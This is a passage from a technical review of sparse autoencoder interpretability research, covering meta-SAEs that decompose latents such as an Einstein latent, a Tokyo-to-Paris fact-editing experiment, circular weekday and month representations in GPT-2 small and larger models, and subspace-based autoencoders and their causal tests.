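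The coefficients also allow a rough estimate of how much of the Einstein direction is missing. If the six directions were perpendicular, the coefficients were the best possible and the offset made no difference, the six directions would reproduce a share of its squared length equal to the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 0.37. More than 60% would be left over.

Other decompositions vary in quality. A latent for rugby activates meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R", and activities or processes. One for the Android operating system activates meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge some cherry-picking in these examples, but they also show randomly chosen latents. One, for "parted" as in "parted ways", activates meta-latents for ending or stopping, for parts and portions, and for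 crossings, among others. The most frequently active meta-latent appears in 2% of all decompositions and has no clear meaning. Bussmann and colleagues suggest it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain poorly.

They also used a meta-SAE to study feature splitting, this time training it on the decoder directions of all eight dictionaries in the size series. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent for "talk" activates a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. At the next size it splits into several narrower latents. Bussmann and colleagues count seven but list six, and all six activate the same meta-latent for talking. One activates nothing else, while the others add further meta-latents:

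- "Talk" as a noun adds verbs used as nouns, and conversation.
- "Talk" at the start of a sentence adds imperatives.
- "Talk" in phrases like "let's talk about" adds "let's" or "I want to", and being about a topic.
- "Talking" in phrases like "talking point" adds verbs used as adjectives, and profane language.
- "Talking" or "chatting" adds conversation.

Apart from the profane language, this looks like one core meaning with details added. But the training set probably exaggerates the pattern. A broad latent tends to appear in nearly the same form in several of the eight dictionaries, so giving it its own meta-latent reduces the meta-SAE's training loss more. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that this largely explains why the broad "talk" latent uses only one meta-latent.

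### How much the meta-latents capture

According to Leask and colleagues, the meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. This shows that the latents have a lot in common, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would reproduce only about 5% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction in 768 dimensions.

The unexplained 45% is also large compared with the 7% or so of variance in the model's activations that Bloom's original layer 8 autoencoder misses. The unexplained part probably includes much of what makes each latent distinctive. Suppose that 100 latents for individual scientists each combine a shared direction with a perpendicular one of their own, both at a strength of about 0.7. A single meta-latent for the shared direction would explain half of every latent, but nothing that distinguishes Einstein from Edison. Bussmann and colleagues recognise that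 Einstein is more than the sum of the meta-latents, and they leave open whether the remainder is unique or could be decomposed further.

To check whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each latent, and then an explanation of each meta-latent based on the latents that activate it. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

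The test is easy in one respect: the four wrong options were random latents, so "science" alone would usually be enough to distinguish the Einstein latent from them. The latent being tested may also have contributed to the explanations of its own meta-latents. The result is good evidence that the meta-latents carry information about a latent's topic, but it doesn't show that they are more basic than the latent.

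### Would a smaller dictionary do as well?

The meta-latents for Einstein look a lot like the closest latents in the ordinary dictionary of 3,072. More generally, Bussmann and colleagues found that many meta-latents have no close match (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in the dictionary of 49,152 that the meta-SAE was meant to explain, but often have one in the dictionary of 3,072. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from the four smallest dictionaries in the series and retrained the encoder. Leask and colleagues see this as evidence that latents in large dictionaries are compositions of latents from smaller ones.

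However, the two methods group the large dictionary's latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked every pair of latents that share a meta-latent. For comparison, they linked every pair in which both latents were similar to the same latent in the dictionary of 3,072. They chose the similarity threshold so that both methods produced the same number of links, and only 28.92% of the links were the same.

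That is still well above chance. No meta-latent is active on more than about 2% of the latents, so the links can cover at most about 8% of all possible pairs, and two random sets of links would overlap by no more than that. Some of the disagreement may also come from the different rules for making links. The meta-SAE links a latent to a few meta-latents that together add up to its direction, whereas the comparison links it to any latent that is similar enough on its own, even if several of them repeat the same information.

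A fairer comparison would use sparse regression to find a few latents from the smaller dictionary that add up to each direction in the larger one. Bussmann and colleagues thought this might well give similar results, and one of them said in the comments that they had not checked but expected many of the findings to look much the same. In that case, the main advantages of a meta-SAE would be the mild ones of needing less compute to train than a small autoencoder and giving more control over the number of active units.

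A commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE likely describes common topics in less detail than an ordinary autoencoder does, and rare topics in more detail. An ordinary autoencoder trains mostly on common topics because they appear in more tokens, while a meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, however rarely it fires.

### Giving Tokyo the euro

If meta-latents are real parts of a latent, changing one should change one property without affecting the others. Bussmann and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark for editing individual facts about things such as cities. They used three cities (Paris, Tokyo and Cairo) and four attributes (country, language, continent and currency). GPT-2 small is poor at generating these facts, so they compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers instead of generated text.

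They first switched off the Tokyo latent and set the Paris latent to its usual strength, which changed all four answers about Tokyo to the answers for Paris. For a finer edit, they rebuilt the Tokyo latent's direction without three of its four meta-latents (city references, names starting with "T", and Japan) and added one that the Paris latent activates, for features of words in Romance languages. Each cell in the table gives the preferred answer and how many times as probable it is as the other city's answer, calculated from their log-probabilities.

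| Attribute | No change | Paris latent instead of Tokyo | Edited meta-latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan, 330 | France, 11,000 | Japan, 2.7 |
| Language | Japanese, 930 | French, 72 | French, 3.8 |
| Continent | Asia, 11 | Europe, 3.7 | Asia, 3.5 |
| Currency | Yen, 43 | Euro, 2.4 | Euro, 5.9 |

After the edit, GPT-2 links Tokyo with French and the euro but still places it in Japan, a result that simply swapping the two latents could not achieve. However, the edit nearly changed the country too, since "Japan" went from 330 times as probable as "France" to only 2.7 times. All of the probabilities are also tiny. Even without the edit, "Japan" gets only about 1 in 70,000, perhaps because the test scored the words without the leading space that GPT-2's word tokens normally include. Bussmann and colleagues did not check what else the edit changed.

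They found the edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, or 256 combinations counting each choice of what to remove from Tokyo and what to add from Paris. The successful edits changed the currency alone, the currency and language, those two and the country, or all four attributes. None changed the country without the language, or the language without the currency. The same pattern would appear if the edits only moved the activation different distances from Tokyo towards Paris, with each attribute changing at its own point along the way. Trying different mixtures of the two original latents would test this.

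One successful edit, which moves Tokyo to France, is also hard to explain because it uses a meta-latent labelled "-us substrings", and "Paris" contains no such string. Bussmann and colleagues considered whether the ending might identify Paris among major capitals, but found this explanation unsatisfactory.

### Does "decomposable" mean "not atomic"?

Bussmann and colleagues argue that there was never a good reason to expect latents to be atomic. Einstein is always a physicist and always German-born, so GPT-2 small probably represents those properties whenever it represents Einstein. The sparsity penalty then favours a single latent for Einstein and these properties, just as it can favour one for red triangles. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* had already warned of this effect.

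This makes combined latents likely, but a meta-SAE can't confirm that a particular latent is a combination. It detects overlapping directions, which could overlap for other reasons. For example, GPT-2 small might handle Einstein as a single unit and place it near physics and Germany because similar words tend to follow all three. The meta-SAE would then find much the same decomposition.

One commenter similarly objected that a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE might be possible even for an ideal dictionary. One of the researchers replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, though such units might be neither possible nor desirable. By that standard, explaining 55% of the variance is strong evidence that these latents are not atomic. But if an atomic latent is one that the model uses as a whole, the evidence has to come from interventions,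 and the Tokyo experiment is too limited to show whether these latents are atomic.

Bussmann and colleagues relate the problem to two philosophical accounts of concepts, one in which a complex concept contains simpler concepts as parts, and another in which it is connected to them by the inferences people tend to draw. If the second account fits GPT-2 small better, "Einstein" could be connected to "physics" without containing it, and the latents would form a network of relations rather than a hierarchy of wholes and parts. The researchers sympathise with the first account but do not commit to either.

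They also say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were only about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. A meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents again, and a smaller one may just find common combinations of combinations. The number of parts each latent splits into is also partly their choice, since they set the average at four after limited experimentation.

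*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* argues that an atomic set of features exists. If it does, increasingly large autoencoders should recover a growing set of stable latents. Autoencoders trained on two large embedding models (which turn texts into vectors for comparison) did this, so not everything changes with dictionary size. However, common combinations of features could also be stable, so stability across sizes, like agreement between training runs, does not establish that the latents are atomic.

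Another follow-up tested decomposability with text instead of decoder directions. A reader of the original post asked ChatGPT to divide the descriptions of latents from a Gemma 2 model into five parts and write three sentences for each part. About 35% of the latents responded to all the parts, and others responded to only some. For example, a latent described as covering Denmark's history and politics fired mostly on war, especially the German occupation. About a third of the latents never fired, often because ChatGPT had described a symbol, such as a curly bracket, instead of writing it. Dividing a latent's description into parts that sound natural to a human is therefore a poor guide to what the latent responds to.

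### Training latents that are harder to decompose

If the training objective causes some of the overlap, a meta-SAE should explain less variance when the objective is changed. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Matryoshka training keeps broad latents useful even when narrower ones exist. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the largest Matryoshka dictionary's directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. This share rose with dictionary size for ordinary dictionaries but stayed about the same for Matryoshka ones. Some of the overlap therefore comes from how the autoencoder is trained rather than from the model, although most of it remained with Matryoshka training.

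Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, took the more direct approach of penalising similar decoder directions during training. Their measure of composition, also based on a meta-SAE, fell by 15%. Some reduction is almost inevitable, since a meta-SAE relies on the similarities that the penalty removes. Language models explained the resulting latents about as well as those of other autoencoders, so reducing the overlap did not make the latents noticeably clearer.

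In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) made the meta-SAE part of the training itself. For each decoder direction d and its reconstruction d̂ by the meta-SAE, the main autoencoder's loss includes a penalty:

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE rebuilds the direction perfectly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ² determines how quickly it falls, and a second constant sets the penalty's weight in the loss. With σ² = 1, a direction of length 1 with a squared error of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.64. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder and five for the meta-SAE. The first ten push the main autoencoder's directions away from their reconstructions, and the next five train the meta-SAE to rebuild the new directions.

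Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small, and measured overlap as the average absolute correlation between the activations of each pair of latents. The best settings reduced overlap by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210, but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. At the highest penalty weight, overlap increased by 2.6% to 3.8%.

The reduction may be smaller than 7.5%. To see how much overlap varies by chance, Levinson trained four more autoencoders without the penalty. Their overlap averaged about 0.00215 and varied very little. Compared with that average, the best settings reduced overlap by only about 2%, unless Levinson measured the two sets differently.

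Levinson also scored, from −1 to 1, how well a language model could use each latent's description to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary autoencoder. In a less complete test on Gemma 2 9B, the same settings raised the score by 8.6%, while overlap results were mixed.

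Levinson's examples involve a different problem from the Einstein example. The ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the word "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training produced a separate latent for each meaning. The two meanings occur in different sentences, whereas Einstein is always both a physicist and German-born, and Levinson accepts that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry. The separate latents for "too" were also no easier to describe. The original latent scored 0.727, while the new ones scored 0.681 for "too hot" and 0.174 for "me too".

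## The geometric arrangement of latents

Decoder directions can overlap because the latents share parts, which is the assumption behind meta-SAEs, or because of how a whole family of latents is arranged. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, for example, the latents for the days of the week produce activations that lie around a circle in calendar order, a pattern that examining the latents one at a time would not reveal.

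In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used Bloom's autoencoders to find the circle of days of the week. They questioned the common assumption that a model represents every feature along a single direction. If the day of the week is one feature that needs two dimensions, a latent for Monday represents only part of it. The title caused some debate because the circle lies in a flat plane and is linear in that sense, but the researchers dispute only that one dimension is always enough.

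### What counts as a multi-dimensional feature

Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together on a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it in one of two ways.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either of two ways. In the first, the new coordinates are statistically independent. The paper's example is latitude and longitude, since every place has both but they describe separate facts about it. In the second, the feature is a mixture, where some inputs lie on a lower-dimensional piece, such as a line, and the rest lie entirely off it. The paper's example is dog breed, if each breed has its own direction and only one breed applies at a time.

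Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

- The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other (their mutual information), at whichever of 1,000 rotations makes this lowest. Despite the name, a high value means that the feature is hard to separate.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. The band extends a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line to either side. A high value suggests a mixture.

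On artificial data, the best band contained 64% of the points from a mixture and 18% of those from an irreducible feature. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both scores describe only the distribution of the activations, so they can't show whether the model uses the feature as a unit.

### Why a circle produces many latents

Suppose the model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular axes can describe every point on the circle, but latents cannot have negative activations. An autoencoder with latents only along these axes, and no offset, would therefore need four of them, pointing north, south, east and west. Most days would then activate two latents at once, so the L1 penalty would be lower if each day had its own latent, just as it can be lower with a separate latent for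 red triangles.

The seven latents would have the following cosine similarities. The last column assumes that half of each direction's squared length comes from a component that all seven share.

| Days apart | Angle around the circle | Cosine, flat circle | Cosine with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 103° | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.05 |

In the simplest version of their search, Engels and colleagues link latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected group as a cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, each day's latent links to the next around the flat circle, so all seven end up in one cluster, even though the latents for Monday and Wednesday point in slightly opposite directions. With a threshold of 0.7, which Leask and colleagues used to match latents between dictionaries, each day would form its own cluster.

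Engels and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial circles. With ten latents for one circle, the latents' directions spread out around it. In another test, they trained an autoencoder on points from two circles in perpendicular planes, and clustering its latents recovered both circles.

### Weekdays, months and years at layer 7

Engels and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for Mistral 7B, a larger model. For GPT-2 small they used spectral clustering, which sorts latents into a chosen number of clusters so that similar latents tend to share a cluster. They divided the roughly 25,000 latents of Bloom's layer 7 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 25 latents each.

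For each cluster, the researchers ran text through the autoencoder, set every latent outside the cluster to zero and decoded what remained. They skipped tokens on which no latent in the cluster fired. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the reconstructed activations vary most, and looked at the first few.

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 clusters by eye. The three most interesting contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which also determined a point's distance from the centre, so they suggest thinking of the overall shape as a cone.

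Engels and colleagues also scored all 1,000 clusters automatically. They averaged each index over up to four planes, then multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the indices were combined another way, the ranks were 8th, 12th and 105th. The scores support what the researchers had seen by eye, though the months' rank depends heavily on the formula.

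Some clusters with no obvious meaning scored higher than the weekdays. Engels and colleagues could not say whether these clusters contain structure they failed to recognise, whether most multi-dimensional features need more than two dimensions, or whether such features are rare. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found only the days and months again.

The circles also depend on how Engels and colleagues reconstructed the activations. If only one latent in the cluster fires on a token, the reconstructed point must lie along that latent's decoder direction. The plot would then show separate spokes even if the original activations filled the space between them. The calendar order is still informative, because the method doesn't force Monday's direction to be next to Tuesday's.

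### The causal tests used other models

Engels and colleagues used questions like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" to find out whether a model computes with such a circle. GPT-2 answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. Since GPT-2 cannot do calendar arithmetic, they could not test whether it uses its circles for this task.

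They ran the causal tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B instead. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They found a plane in which the activations for the starting day or month form a circle, moved the activation to the position of another day or month in that plane, and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day or month.

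Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday test in Mistral using the plane they had found by clustering latents. At layer 8, the intervention worked slightly less well than with a plane fitted to the questions themselves. When they used the same layer 8 planes at layer 6, the one from the latents still worked, but the fitted one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that clustering latents can find a plane that Mistral uses. For GPT-2 small, they showed only that the circles exist.

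In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle of days, and "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the angle around the circle might represent time continuously.

### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested that suggestion, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday over many sentences, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation at the weekday token around the curve in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly between days.

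They also measured how strongly a very small change to the layer 2 activation affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. The stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. These regions resemble the plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test on Mistral 7B and on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

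| Model | Small change along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | In an unrelated direction | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found that the output changes smoothly as the activation moves around the ring, but they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but intervened at layer 2, and found that the output changed in steps. Later layers seem to pull intermediate points towards one day or another, and few layers remain to do this after an intervention near the output.

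In the remaining experiments, all on Llama, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything that the arcs between days might represent. They first tested the time of day, giving the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 different hours. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

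They then had the model predict an hour from prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction taken from the difference between "late" and "early" sentences changed it by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring.

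For sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. These activations did not fill the arcs between days either.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week looked widely scattered at first. Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the other six days into the same passage and found that the context mostly shifts all seven activations together. After they removed this common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

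These results make a continuous weekday ring unlikely in Llama, at least for the meanings Gupta and colleagues tested. The sensitivity results are less conclusive than the others, because Gupta and colleagues say it is not yet certain that low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces, and because changes in the scores for the weekday names account for part of the pattern. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

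If the weekday feature consists of seven separate spokes, it fails the strict definition of irreducibility. A line along the Monday spoke contains every Monday and no other day, which makes the feature a mixture. The softer mixture index does not detect this because no single line contains very many of the points. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that continuity would lower the index further, but they did not require it.

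The finding that the days of the week lie in calendar order still holds, and Engels and colleagues observed it directly in GPT-2 small. Neither their study nor that of Gupta and colleagues shows whether GPT-2 small has stable points at the seven days or uses the circle for anything. Of the models tested, GPT-2 XL is the most similar to GPT-2 small, and it showed the weakest effect, and only along the ring. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle in its calculations.

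### Why the days are in order

In the 2024 post *SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argued more generally from such patterns that superposition explains how a model can fit in more features than it has dimensions, but not how the latents are positioned relative to one another.

If the days of the week are about equally common and rarely occur together, superposition in its basic form can't explain why the model arranges them around a circle in calendar order. It gives a reason to keep interference low, but swapping Tuesday's direction with Friday's would hardly change the interference. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, and only one is the calendar order. For twelve months, there are about 20 million.

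In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained a toy network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network put the groups in perpendicular subspaces, so features overlapped only within their own group. This could explain why the days share a small subspace, since a token can name only one of them, but it doesn't explain their order.

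The circular order of the days may come from the training text. Gupta and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace such geometric arrangements to correlations and symmetries in the data. If neighbouring days tend to appear in similar contexts, a model might give them similar directions even if it does not need a circle for calendar arithmetic. Superposition and the statistics of text could then be enough to explain the circle, which would make it weaker evidence about how the model computes.

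Engels and colleagues instead propose revising the hypothesis, and they describe their evidence for the revision as preliminary. In their version, an activation is a sum of many irreducible features, each of which can have several dimensions. The features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. This version allows a circle inside a feature but does not predict one.

### How many latents share a subspace?

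Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents a feature would need if it really filled its subspace continuously. Suppose the feature has d dimensions and length t, the autoencoder may use only k latents for it at a time, and the error may not exceed ε. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents N must satisfy:

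N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

C is a constant that does not depend on the error. For a circle, d is 2. With one active latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error roughly doubles the number of latents. On a full circle of radius 1, keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced latents, and keeping it to at most 0.05 takes 63. For a three-dimensional feature, the exponent is 2, so halving the error takes about four times as many latents.

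Once k reaches d, a fixed set of d directions can describe the feature exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the L1 penalty still favours adding more latents, for the same reason that it favours a separate latent for each day. Their proof assumes that the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and that each latent has the best possible activation. The proof does not apply to TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

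The dispute over spokes affects how much of this applies. Seven discrete days need only seven latents, one for each, to be described accurately. Position in GPT-2 small is a better example of a curve that an autoencoder has to cover piece by piece. Engels and colleagues cite work by Adam Yedidia showing that the model's position vectors form a helix. The roughly 50 positional latents in layer 0 each cover a stretch of positions.

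Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of the published autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B to see how common such redundancy is. For every cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of dimensions needed to capture at least 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 small and 1.67 for Mistral 7B.

A ratio of 2.18 (for example, 24 latents in 11 dimensions) indicates less redundancy than it seems to, because the 80% cutoff raises the ratio for any cluster. Even 24 perpendicular latents, which have no redundancy, would need only 19 dimensions to reach 80%, a ratio of about 1.26. An ideal circle of seven weekdays in two dimensions has a ratio of 3.5, and an ideal circle of twelve months has a ratio of 6. The typical cluster in GPT-2 small therefore shows some redundancy, but much less than these circles do.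 Some of this redundancy is inevitable because the clustering groups similar directions.

### Autoencoders built from subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi also designed an autoencoder, SASA, whose units are small groups of directions. For each token, it activates the groups with the strongest response and lets every direction in an active group take any value, positive or negative. A penalty also encourages each group to use fewer dimensions when fewer are enough.

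SASA was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, where Engels and colleagues had found the circles. It had 4,096 groups of six directions, for the same total as Bloom's 24,576 latents, and activated 20 groups per token. One group, number 1,473, responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each of these occupies its own region within the group's six dimensions. Clustering had found these families separately, so a learned group does not necessarily correspond to a single feature.

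Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same number of directions, both in total and active. One test used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. For each family, they chose the units that best detected it, then trained a simple classifier on those units to identify the member, for example which weekday a token named. With at most six directions per family, the classifiers identified 86.2% of members correctly from SASA's units, compared with 68.9% from those of BatchTopK, the best of the others. With up to 24 directions, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%. Ordinary latents therefore also contained largely the same information, but it was spread over more of them.

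SASA also showed less absorption, a failure in which a concept's usual latents are weak or inactive on some examples and other latents carry it instead. Absorption averaged 23.9% across the ten families, against 46.4% for the best alternative. This comparison somewhat favours SASA because it counts a group of six directions as one unit, the same as a single ordinary latent. With groups of two, SASA's absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as the best alternative's. Its advantage also nearly disappeared in a dictionary twice as large with 240 active directions.

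The groups have drawbacks. SASA's loss recovered, with a zeroed activation as the baseline, was 98.7%, compared with 99.6% or 99.7% for the others, so substituting its reconstructions increased the model's loss about three to four times as much. Explanations written by a language model also predicted the activity of its units slightly less well, at 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4%. A group that covers several related things may be harder to describe in a sentence.

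Dalili and Mahdavi, like Engels and colleagues, looked for causal evidence in Mistral 7B. Removing one group's subspace from that model cut the total probability of month names from 86% to 41% in sentences where a month was expected. This shows that the subspace matters for producing a month, but not that the model uses the positions of the months within it.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) kept single latents but changed the space in which the autoencoder compares them with an activation. Cosine similarity in the residual stream treats all 768 dimensions alike, although later layers respond much more to some directions than to others. In one version, the researchers estimated how strongly a small change in each direction affects the final layer, on average, and kept only the most influential directions (512 at layer 7 of GPT-2 small). In another, the autoencoder learned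 a linear transformation to apply to the activation before choosing latents, and it used the same directions to choose latents and to reconstruct the activation.

They compared their autoencoders with Bloom's at layer 7 and with OpenAI's TopK autoencoder at layer 8, matching dictionary size and approximate sparsity in each case. Their autoencoders did better on SAEBench, a standard set of tests in which a classifier sorts texts using only a few latents. On SAE Probes, a broader set of 113 classification datasets, the gains were marginal.

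Noroozi and colleagues did not study clusters or circles, and better classification doesn't show that the new latents are arranged more faithfully. But their method gives a reason to question the clustering results, because a linear transformation can change which latents are close together. A cluster found by cosine similarity in the original stream might split or merge with others if the comparison gave more weight to the directions that later layers use.

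### Subspaces tested on GPT-2 small itself

Huang and Hahn provide the causal evidence on GPT-2 small that the work on circles lacks, though for different and mostly much larger subspaces. They used circuits that earlier researchers had traced, so they knew which information the model uses at particular points. Four of their five tests come from the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues and concern the previous token, the repeated name, and that name's position at two layers. The fifth uses a task in which the model completes a range of years and must choose an end year later than the starting year.

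In each test, Huang and Hahn divided the residual stream into subspaces. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with values from a sentence that differed only in the relevant information, and measured how much the output changed. If the division matches the model's own variables, nearly all the effect should come from one subspace.

They summarised this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for the whole effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

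They obtained one set of subspaces by clustering autoencoder latents, with a method adapted from Engels and colleagues. Their own method, which uses no autoencoder, rotates the 768 axes and divides them into blocks so that, within each block, every activation has another close by. If a block holds one variable with a limited set of values, its activations should bunch together.

The table shows averages over the five tests. The second and third columns show each subspace's effect divided by its number of dimensions and by its variance, respectively, because a larger subspace can have a larger effect simply due to its size.

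| Source of the subspaces | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Principal components (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Clustered latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Overall, the clustered latents score below the 0.6 mark, while Huang and Hahn's method scores above it. Before adjusting for dimension, the two are nearly equal, and the clustered latents do better on both tests at layer 8. They fall behind mainly after the adjustment, which suggests that their effects tend to be concentrated in large subspaces. Huang and Hahn's method also has an advantage because they chose its settings based on its results on these same tests. Clusters of latents therefore capture information that GPT-2 small uses, though they may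 be too broad to isolate it cleanly.

Huang and Hahn's own method gave the clearest result. It divided the stream after layer 4 into 11 blocks, and one block of 64 dimensions carried nearly all the information about the previous token. Replacing that block's contents had an effect of 3.60, compared with 0.03 for the next block. Other blocks seemed to hold the current token, the position in the text and the general topic, and two had no clear meaning.

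The task with years comes closest to testing one of the three circles, and the clustered latents had a raw score of 0.71 on it. This shows that information about the starting year is concentrated in few subspaces, but it doesn't show that the model uses the years' positions on a circle. There is reason for caution because, according to Engels and colleagues, an earlier study of the same task by Hanna and colleagues found that numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape in the model's activations, and that this shape plays no causal role.

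## Tests against concepts and tasks whose answers are known

Huang and Hahn could test subspaces of GPT-2 small because earlier work had established what information the model passes along at certain points. Other researchers have tested individual latents in a similar way. If the model must keep track of two names, or of a city's country and continent, they can check whether some latents track each variable and whether changing those latents changes only that variable. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, complain that most earlier work used measures that don't require known answers and whose practical relevance is unclear.

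Latents can fail such a test because the score depends on something other than the quality of the autoencoder, such as reconstruction error, or because GPT-2 small barely encodes the facts in question.

### A dictionary built from the answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the indirect-object task. They describe each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary, in the earlier example), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit relies on these attributes. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues compute a vector, for example:

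v(Mary) = average activation when Mary is the indirect object − average activation over all sentences

Suppose a head's activation averages (1, 2) over all sentences and (3, 2) over those in which Mary is the indirect object. The vector for Mary, v(Mary), is the difference, (2, 0). The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. Changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna means subtracting v(Mary) and adding v(Anna).

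They call the result a supervised dictionary because they built it from the known answers. They computed it for the 26 heads in the circuit from 20,000 sentences using 216 names, and checked it on another 5,000 sentences. They use it as a reference for what a good autoencoder could achieve, and compare autoencoders with it in three ways.

The first comparison tests how well reconstructions approximate the activations of a group of heads. It replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the usual logit difference (about 3.3) remains. It also does the reverse, removing the reconstructions and keeping only the average activations and whatever the reconstructions missed. If the reconstructions contained everything relevant, this should reduce the logit difference as much as replacing the activations with their averages.

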